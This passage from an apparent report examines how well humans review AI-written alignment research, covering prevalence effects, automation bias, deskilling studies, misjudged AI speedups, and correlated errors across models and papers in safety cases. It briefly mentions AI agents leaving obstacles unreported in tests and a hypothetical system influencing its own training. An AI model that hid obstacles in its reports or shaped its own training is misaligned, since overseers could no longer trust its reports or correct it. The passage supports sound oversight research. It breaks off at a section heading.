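The table assumes that the reviewer's hit rate stays the same, which may be too optimistic. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modeled on baggage screening. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People seemed to stop searching sooner when they seldom found anything.

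Many of the misses may have been motor errors. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last response, the effect largely disappeared. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that with harder, more realistic images, it persisted even when people could correct themselves.

The effect also appears when professionals do their ordinary jobs. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

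In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a shift in the threshold. People's d′ hardly changed, but when targets were rare they needed stronger evidence before reporting one, so they made fewer false alarms and missed more targets. This is largely sensible, because if flawed papers are rare, a slightly suspicious paper is probably fine. But the right threshold also depends on how much harm a miss would do, and missing an error in a result that a safety assessment relies on could be far worse than spending a day on unnecessary checking.

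Suppose that AI-written work improves until only 1% of it is flawed, and the reviewer reacts by flagging just 1% of the sound papers. By the earlier calculation, she catches about 2 of the 10 flawed papers in every 1,000 and accepts the other 8. She accepted 120 when 30% of papers were flawed, so the results are still much safer with the better AI system, unless the volume of work grows about fifteenfold. But they are safer almost entirely because the AI system is more reliable, so a safety case would be wrong to count her approval as a strong second check.

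The effect could plausibly carry over from searching images to reviewing research, since both require deciding when to stop looking. But the visual experiments don't show how large it would be, because a report can take hours to read rather than seconds, and its reviewer can reason about what should be there. For some judgments, rarity has the opposite effect. David Levari and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to decide whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the volunteers started rejecting ambiguous ones that they would have accepted before. A reviewer of mostly good AI work might therefore overlook more hidden bugs while becoming stricter about whether a control experiment is good enough.

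### Testing alignment reviewers

A reviewer's skill is also harder to measure when flawed papers are rare. To estimate a hit rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a laboratory needs around 92 papers with known flaws. To find that many, it would have to collect about 310 papers if 30% are flawed, or about 9,200 if 1% are, and then determine whether each one is flawed.

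Planting errors avoids both problems and could also serve as regular training. Researchers already plant errors in machine learning papers, though they do it to test AI systems. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to alter published conference papers so that each altered version contained an error that invalidated one of its main claims, then filtered out the trivial changes. This produced 713 pairs of papers and errors. A laboratory could give its reviewers similar papers, mixed with sound ones to measure false alarms too. It would need to keep the flawed papers rare, since the mammography result suggests that a test with many of them would overstate the reviewers' everyday hit rate.

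The planted errors may also differ from the ones that AI agents make. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and single AI systems caught 30 to 71 of them. He cautions that nobody knows how this mix compares with the errors in real papers. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. If people also tend to miss omissions, a test made up mainly of wrong formulas would not measure how often they miss faults like the unreported obstacles in OpenAI's tests.

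A laboratory can score a test of reviewers only if it knows which papers are flawed, and experts don't always agree about that, even in mathematics. To build an answer key for testing an automated proof checker, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) started with referees' verdicts on the 39 AI-written solutions from First Proof's second round. It excluded the solutions from one error-prone AI system and any others on which the referees disagreed, which left 16.

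An examiner can test reviewers by planting errors they will agree on afterward, such as a bug in training code or a false citation in an argument. But the hardest alignment questions may have no known answers to test against. For example, the examiner doesn't know which beliefs about how a much more capable model will behave are mistaken, so she can't plant one.

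## What relying on AI does to a researcher's skill and confidence

A test with planted errors measures how well a reviewer catches errors on the day she takes it. If she works with AI systems every day, her score may soon be out of date. Relying on AI could lead her to accept errors she would have caught alone, and over months or years it could weaken her reviewing skills. She might not notice either change. Researchers have looked for all these effects, but mostly in doctors, programmers and students, and rarely in people who judge research.

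### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, formally defines the term. The bias leads people to make commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Doctors can follow wrong AI advice even after training in how to evaluate AI output. In a trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using and criticizing language models diagnosed six written cases. They could choose whether to look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half, chosen at random, were offered recommendations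 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for those offered unaltered recommendations. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 29 percentage points lower.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that we can't tell from this trial whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. We also can't tell how the physicians would have done without AI. The comparison group had correct advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

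Experiments that include an unaided comparison suggest that the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below its usual level. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers. On 18 consulting tasks within the AI system's abilities, people who used it did more work, faster and to a higher standard. But on one problem chosen to be beyond its abilities, AI users were 19% less likely to find the right answer than people working without it.

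Experience offers some protection against accepting an AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than this invented one, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings, so the size of the effect in practice could be quite different. The effect also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat, and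 clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of the cases.

Omission errors may be a bigger concern for research, where the fault is often a missing control or an unreported obstacle. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small, and the test set contained unusually many AI errors.

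A second check is weaker when the person doing it relies on the first, and these two rates show by how much. Suppose an AI checker finds 90 of every 100 flaws in a set of papers, and the reviewer confirms all of those. If she examines the rest as she would have alone, she catches 7 of the remaining 10 flaws and misses 3. If she relies on the checker as those readers did, she catches 4 and misses 6. She still does far better than she would without the checker, when she would miss about 29 of the 100. But anyone who treated her and the checker as independent in a safety case would understate the number of missed flaws by half.

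Large trials also show that AI can improve human judgment. Sánchez reports that Swedish radiologists reading mammograms detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that the support reduced their reading work by 44%. A reviewer who ignored AI advice to avoid automation bias would lose benefits like these. People can also rely on AI too little. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions.

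Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how easily people can check the advice. When an AI system marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can examine that spot herself. If it instead proposes a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking the diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it herself. No trial has tested this explanation, although *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. If the explanation is right, AI help should be safest for tasks such as finding a bug in training code, where the reviewer can run the corrected version. It should be riskiest when an agent interprets what an experiment implies about a more capable model.

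Some of these effects have little to do with AI itself. In one experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Researchers have always had to decide how far to trust knowledgeable colleagues, but AI can offer an opinion on every result, at any hour and in every subfield, which few colleagues do.

### Losing a skill through lack of practice

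Automation bias can disappear as soon as the advice stops, but a loss of skill would remain. Bainbridge (1983) argued in an essay on industrial control rooms that automation takes away the practice its human supervisors need. Engineers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for faults, diagnose them and take over if necessary. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so after enough time monitoring, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one", as Inner Airmanship (2018) quotes her.

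Bainbridge called this an irony because the person takes over when something has gone wrong, and so needs to be more skilled than an ordinary operator. The person is also left with whatever tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. A reviewer of AI research could end up in a similar position if agents handle the standard experiments and pass on only the ambiguous ones. She would face the hardest questions without the practice that earlier researchers got from hundreds of easier cases. The analogy is imperfect, since a reviewer who reads code and argues with an agent gets more mental exercise than someone watching a dial.

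The most widely reported evidence of this effect from modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced a system to highlight possible growths on the screen and used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years in the profession.

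Poland also suspended its screening program during this period, in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully with or without AI, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways that the records didn't capture.

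One figure in the study gives some support to these other explanations. After the system arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they used it, also below the original 28.4%. If doctors had only lost unaided skill, we would expect the AI to have made up for at least most of the loss. A change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without AI. The AI-assisted rate is too uncertain to settle the matter.

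Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades, which is another reason to doubt that the doctors had forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in effort or attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

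A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, then fell to 36.3% afterward. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was about the same as the first, so they found no measurable gain or loss of skill in this group after the AI was removed.

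The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, which overlaps with the Polish result. The AI also didn't help those doctors while they were using it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Together, the studies leave open whether a few months with AI weakens an expert's skill at all, though a large loss looks unlikely.

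Longer reliance may erode skills more. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system continuously for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered one group of accountants, and the system was ordinary software. But the case closely fits Bainbridge's description, and no study of modern AI has yet covered nearly as long a period of use.

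### Never acquiring the skill

Bainbridge assumed that people had once done the machine's work by hand. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) observes that many systems today were automated from the start, so nobody ever learned to do the work manually. People who enter alignment research now could end up in a similar position. A senior researcher who has stopped writing experiments can probably relearn what she has forgotten, and she remembers roughly what competent work felt like. A junior researcher who has always delegated experiments to AI has no earlier skill to recover or compare herself against.

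The evidence is stronger here, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn something with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant, which would write the complete code if asked. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

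The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. A reviewer needs much the same skill, and these engineers seem to have gained it from the frustrating work that an AI assistant is best at removing.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups.

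| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then delegated everything | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

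The groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. Still, those who kept asking the AI to find and fix what was wrong scored lowest. They did plenty of work and took longer than any other group, but the AI did the diagnosis. A junior reviewer who asks a second model to check every result could likewise get little practice at finding errors.

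Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger trial of nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students, which Tsipursky summarizes. Some students practiced with a chatbot that gave them answers. They scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Other students used a tutor designed to make them work through the problem. Their practice scores were 127% higher, and on the exam they did about as well as students who had never used AI, so the tutor's design prevented the harm but did not measurably improve what students could do alone.

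A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were a great success. AI companies are in much the same position when they count how many tasks their researchers complete. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current records of AI use show people applying skills they already have, but reveal little about whether anyone is acquiring new ones. The paper argues that nobody is measuring whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale, though it does not claim that this is already happening.

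Work done with AI is also a poor guide to which junior researchers are learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. Two users can produce equally good work with AI even if one uses it to practice more effectively and the other uses it instead of practicing. Yao compared the site's records with the entry lists of two major competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns suggest that the competitions' qualifying rounds admit programmers who use AI to practice and screen out those who use it instead of practicing. So the results a new researcher produces with agents probably won't show a laboratory whether she can review an agent's work.

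The effort of asking for help may also affect how much people learn. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for AI help more often when asking was easier. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, though this may be partly because people who struggle with puzzles ask for more help. Agents make asking even easier. Some engineers in the Trio study spent several minutes composing a single question, which may have helped them understand the task, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from tools that don't require this effort.

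### What people keep, and what they can do without

Some people do learn from working with AI. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents who received an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. They resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the less skilled agents improved the most. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it kept part of the improvement. Inexperienced agents also seemed to pick up communication habits from the company's stronger agents.

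Tsipursky's tentative explanation is that the support agents had to adapt each suggestion to a customer and then saw how the customer reacted, while the students could copy an answer and move on. On this account, the support agents had something close to a kind learning environment. An alignment researcher who uses an AI agent to improve a benchmark score might have one too, but not a researcher who asks it how to interpret the score.

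Researchers can arguably let some skills go. Satellite navigation has made many people worse at finding their way, and most of them manage well anyway. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because an engineer who forgets a command can look it up or ask an AI. A researcher who no longer remembers how to format a graph has lost nothing that a reviewer needs, and she could spend the time she saves designing better control experiments. Forgetting mattered for the accountants mainly because they lost the system.

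This argument is much weaker for a skill that people use to check the AI. A driver finds out that the navigation was wrong when she arrives at the wrong place, but a reviewer who can no longer recognize a badly designed experiment may never find out that it was flawed. Having another AI system check the experiment would help only if that system did not make the same mistakes as the first.

Supervision might also build new skills. Someone who directs twenty agents sees far more experiments than a researcher who runs her own, and may learn which kinds of claim tend to fail, or when a confident report needs a second look. That hope is reasonable, but most of the medical reviewers whom editors rated year after year did not improve with experience. Like them, a supervisor of agents may rarely find out which errors she missed.

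### Whether judging depends on doing

Much of this evidence, including the studies of the mathematics exam, logic puzzles, accountants and support agents, concerns people's ability to do a task. It shows little directly about whether they could judge someone else's work. The studies of physicians and radiologists are closer to reviewing because they measured whether people could tell good advice from bad. Colonoscopy is in between because the doctor does the examination herself, but the researchers measured whether she noticed something abnormal, which a reviewer also has to do.

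People can often judge work they couldn't produce themselves. Shanteau counted livestock judges among the skilled experts, though they did not have to breed the animals, and a reader can follow a proof she could never have found. When reviewers can check an answer independently, for example by looking for a counterexample or testing it on new data, they need less of the producer's skill.

Without such a check, judging research and doing it probably require much of the same knowledge. To notice that an experiment lacks a control, a reviewer has to think of the control, just as she would if she were designing the experiment. The Trio study offers a little direct evidence. The engineers who had written more of their own code were much better at debugging, but the gap was smallest on questions about reading code, which both groups had done during the task. This suggests people mostly learn the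 specific things they practice. A reviewer might not need to write every experiment herself if she regularly had to diagnose errors while reviewing.

That comparison was exploratory and involved only 52 people, so it only weakly supports a general rule. None of these experiments followed experienced researchers who stopped doing research and only reviewed it. Nearly all the skilled reviewers in earlier studies, including First Proof's referees, had learned their subject by doing it, so we can't infer from their performance how well someone who had never done the work would review it. Many alignment researchers may be in that position in ten years.

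### Misjudging the effect of AI on one's own work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, is the best-known evidence that AI users can misjudge their own performance. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and estimated afterward that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions, 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning researchers.

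The programmers had plenty of experience with the work but little chance to learn how AI affected their speed. Each did a given task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, a reviewer who uses AI doesn't see which errors she would have found alone.

A follow-up that began in August 2025 no longer found a slowdown. Programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect, as METR (2026) reported in February. The true speedup was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This reluctance makes it harder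 to measure whether they had lost any skill, though it doesn't show that they had.

People's estimates remain hard to trust even though AI now probably does save them time. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes company data on 22,000 developers that suggest one way such impressions can mislead. Individual developers became more productive, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. A developer could be right that she was writing code faster and still overestimate what the team had gained, because much of the extra work fell on reviewers.

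Not everyone who uses AI overrates its benefits. The engineers who learned Trio with AI correctly reported that they had learned less than the others. Lenharo cites a survey of American healthcare workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Such a general worry isn't a sign of complacency, though it is less useful than knowing which skill has weakened and by how much.

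METR's trial compared perceived with actual speed, but it did not make the comparison most relevant to reviewers, between the share of errors people thought they had caught and the share they actually caught. A person could badly misjudge their speed but accurately judge how many errors they catch, or the reverse. Seeing measured results may make people more cautious, though the evidence is slight. In the May survey, METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's effect on the value of their work than any other group, and METR thinks this may be because they had the earlier trial in mind.

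## Combining many AI results into one estimate of safety

A reviewer who judges every paper correctly can still be far too confident that a new AI system is safe. A safety assessment draws on many results, so she also has to decide how much each one adds to the rest. She can multiply the evidence together if the results are independent. But results that share an assumption, method or source can all be wrong together, and multiplying such correlated evidence can understate the remaining risk by a factor of thousands.

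### Ten favorable papers

Suppose AI agents write ten papers, each testing a new system in a different way. Each paper has a 90% chance of a favorable result if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't, so one favorable result triples the odds of safety. All ten results are favorable. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A reviewer who initially saw a 20% chance that the system was unsafe (odds of 4 to 1 in favor of safety) would now put that chance at about 1 in 236,000.

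Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar set of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose such a shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, an unsafe system would look just like a safe one in every paper.

P(ten favorable | safe) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

P(ten favorable | unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

The ten papers now multiply the odds of safety by only about 10, from 4:1 to 40:1, which leaves a risk of about 2.4%.

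Reading each paper more carefully would not fix this. A reviewer who allowed for the doubtful assumption in each paper separately would correctly raise her estimate of an unsafe system's chance of a favorable result from 30% to 36%. Each paper would then multiply the odds that the system is safe by 2.5, and ten of them would still seem to reduce the risk to about 1 in 38,000. The assumption fails in all ten papers or in none, but she treats it as if it could fail in one and hold in the next.

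More papers of the same kind hardly help. The first three favorable results reduce the risk from 20% to 3.2%, but the other seven only reduce it to 2.4%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false, which further papers can't rule out if they rely on it too.

### What AI-written papers have in common

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated evidence to the agents, the research process and the human reviewers. Agents may share weights, training data and the blind spots of the reward model that scored their work in training. For example, the five agents that developed alignment methods together in the August experiment all ran the same model. Papers by different authors can also share a method, such as one technique for reading a model's internal activity.

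Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. These tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show how strongly errors in whole research papers are correlated.

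Human experts can share mistakes just as thoroughly. Companies often test two versions of a web page by showing each to some visitors. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports that 15 people with at least two years' experience of such tests tried to pick the winners of 50 past tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and did no better when they were confident. But they agreed with one another fairly well, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right.

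Dooskin attributes the result to the experts having learned the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page. He works for a company that sells AI predictions of these tests, and he calls the result exploratory. With only 50 tests, the study could have missed modest skill among the experts. Still, a laboratory that surveys its researchers about risk shouldn't treat fifty similar answers as fifty independent opinions, because the researchers have probably read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues.

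### The effective number of judges

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent opinions a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would produce an average as precise as the group's. This number equals n when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. In between, it can't exceed 1/ρ, however many judges are added. Dooskin estimated a correlation of 0.54 among the 15 experts, which makes them worth about 1.8 independent ones. Even 1.8 overstates their value, because their answers were no better than chance and the formula doesn't account for accuracy.

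*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models like them could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible.

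Even the effective number can understate the risk when a rare failure would affect all the results. In the example of the ten papers, the correlation between favorable results for an unsafe system is only 0.14, which makes the papers worth 4.4 independent ones. A reviewer who used that number would put the risk at about 0.4%, when it is 2.4%. The estimate is too low because an average correlation doesn't capture the one case in ten in which all the papers fail at once.

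### Drawing the dependencies

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from safety engineers, who already have to combine different kinds of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend Bayesian networks for evidence that isn't independent. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show what depends on what, with a table of probabilities for each item. Software calculates how learning one fact changes the probability of the others. The calculation for the ten papers uses a small network in which each paper's result depends on both the system's safety and the shared assumption.

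*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) used such a network to study two kinds of evidence about safety software: a series of tests without failures and a formal check that the program met its specification. Both could mislead if the specification was wrong. In a plausible example, adding the formal check cut the doubt left by testing to a third. In other cases, passing the check made the program look less safe, because the model assumes that any program can pass a check against a wrong specification. A pass can therefore be a sign that the specification is wrong, which casts doubt on the tests too.

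Ten favorable papers can be weaker evidence of safety than four. Suppose that when the shared assumption is false, every paper is certain to be favorable, whether or not the system is safe. The remaining risk then falls to 3.7% after four favorable papers but rises to 5.7% after ten. With working tests, even a safe system would probably have produced at least one unfavorable result by then, so a perfect record suggests that the tests would give favorable results even for an unsafe system. Few reviewers would notice this without doing the calculation.

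Obtaining the probabilities is much harder than drawing the diagram. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) admit that the numbers in their worked network were "plucked from the air". In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve ways of calculating confidence in a safety case, five of them based on Bayesian networks. They found little evidence that any of the methods gave trustworthy answers, and they constructed examples that produced implausible results for nine of the twelve.

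Assuming independence can also make an assessment underconfident when every claim in an argument must be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. All seven parts of the argument had to be true, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part if the parts were independent. Seven claims that each have a 90% chance of being true have a 48% chance of all being true if they are independent, but a 90% chance if they always fail together. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to get, but thought that trying to estimate them improved the safety case.

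Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks mainly for asking "what if" questions, which seems the best use of them here. The table shows how the conclusion from the original ten papers depends on the probability that their shared assumption is false.

| Chance that the assumption is false | Ten papers multiply the odds of safety by | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59,000 | 1 in 236,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.25% |
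| 5% | 20 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.4% |
| 20% | 5 | 4.8% |

Even if nobody knows which row is right, the table shows that the laboratory should investigate the assumption before commissioning an eleventh paper.

### Fewer studies that tell reviewers more

Suppose the laboratory designs one study that would detect a false assumption 90% of the time and would never reject a true one. If the assumption passes, the chance that it is false falls from 10% to 1.1%, and the risk that the system is unsafe falls from 2.4% to about 0.3%. Further papers that rely on the assumption could not achieve these reductions, however many there were.

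Bowkis and colleagues propose a more general way to reduce the number of studies, called compactification. An agent would periodically turn a large body of research into a few new studies, designed to be as informative as possible. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The better its predictions, the higher the new studies would score. People could then check these few studies properly and would have fewer dependencies to think about.

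That score can miss a false assumption shared by all the original papers, because new studies that also make it will predict the papers' conclusions very well. Compactification could therefore save reviewers a lot of reading while preserving the error that matters most. It would be safer to score the new studies partly on whether they could have contradicted the originals. Relying on a few studies also makes a flaw in any one of them matter more, so reviewers would have to spend much of the time they saved checking those few.

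### Varying the methods and the models

A laboratory can also try to keep its studies from all failing for the same reason. If five of the ten papers rely on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false, ten favorable results leave a risk of about 0.3%. That is as good as testing the single assumption directly.

Using models from different developers seems to achieve much less. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 model-prompt combinations as judges to check product labels. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so together the 21 were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still beat every individual judge, unlike Kohli's panel.

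Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false statement. They used 15 models from five families and two ways of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The following formula helps explain why:

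shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts. If both are 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces shared errors to 6.8%. A laboratory that switches to a less accurate model for variety could easily end up with more shared errors.

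Using different methods looks more promising than using different models, because an experiment on a model's internal activity and a test of its behavior can fail for different reasons. But no study here measured how independent such methods are in alignment research, and the same people may interpret both results.

### Dependencies nobody has noticed

All these remedies work best on dependencies that someone has identified, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that others will be unknown. Researchers can't include an assumption in a diagram of dependencies if nobody has noticed it. Checking papers in pairs may also miss dependencies among three or more. Suppose you toss two fair coins and record each result and whether the two match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new system learned to influence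 its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible could become unreliable at once.

A reviewer can still detect some shared errors without knowing their cause. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error, and a reviewer can see this without knowing which statement is true. The check misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one. These errors may be more worrying because they look exactly like agreement on the truth.

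When nobody knows how the evidence overlaps, a reviewer can also count only the strongest part of it. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from an automated analysis of the code. If the two were independent, they would justify 99.5% together, but the cautious figure is 95%. This method avoids false precision, but it ignores the extra support that varied evidence can provide. It also assumes that the 95% is sound and that the second result doesn't undermine the first, as it sometimes did in Littlewood and Wright's model.

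The most useful reply is probably to include the unknown in the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) add an "other doubts" entry when they aren't sure they have listed every source of doubt. In the ten-paper example, the 10% could just as well stand for the chance of any shared failure, including ones nobody has thought of. That number is hard to choose, and alignment research is too young to have a good record of how often whole groups of findings fail together. But writing it down gives other people something specific to dispute. A developer that wants to use those ten papers to lower its risk estimate from 20% to below 0.1% has to believe that the chance of any such failure is less than about 0.4%.

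## Practices that give reviewers feedback and keep them in practice

To sensibly estimate the chance of a shared failure, or anything else in a safety assessment, reviewers need to know how often their own judgments are wrong. They rarely learn this from ordinary reviewing, so their laboratory has to arrange the feedback. Airports, clinical laboratories and academic conferences have tried some ways of doing this, though mostly for work other than judging AI-written research.

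### Predicting results before seeing them

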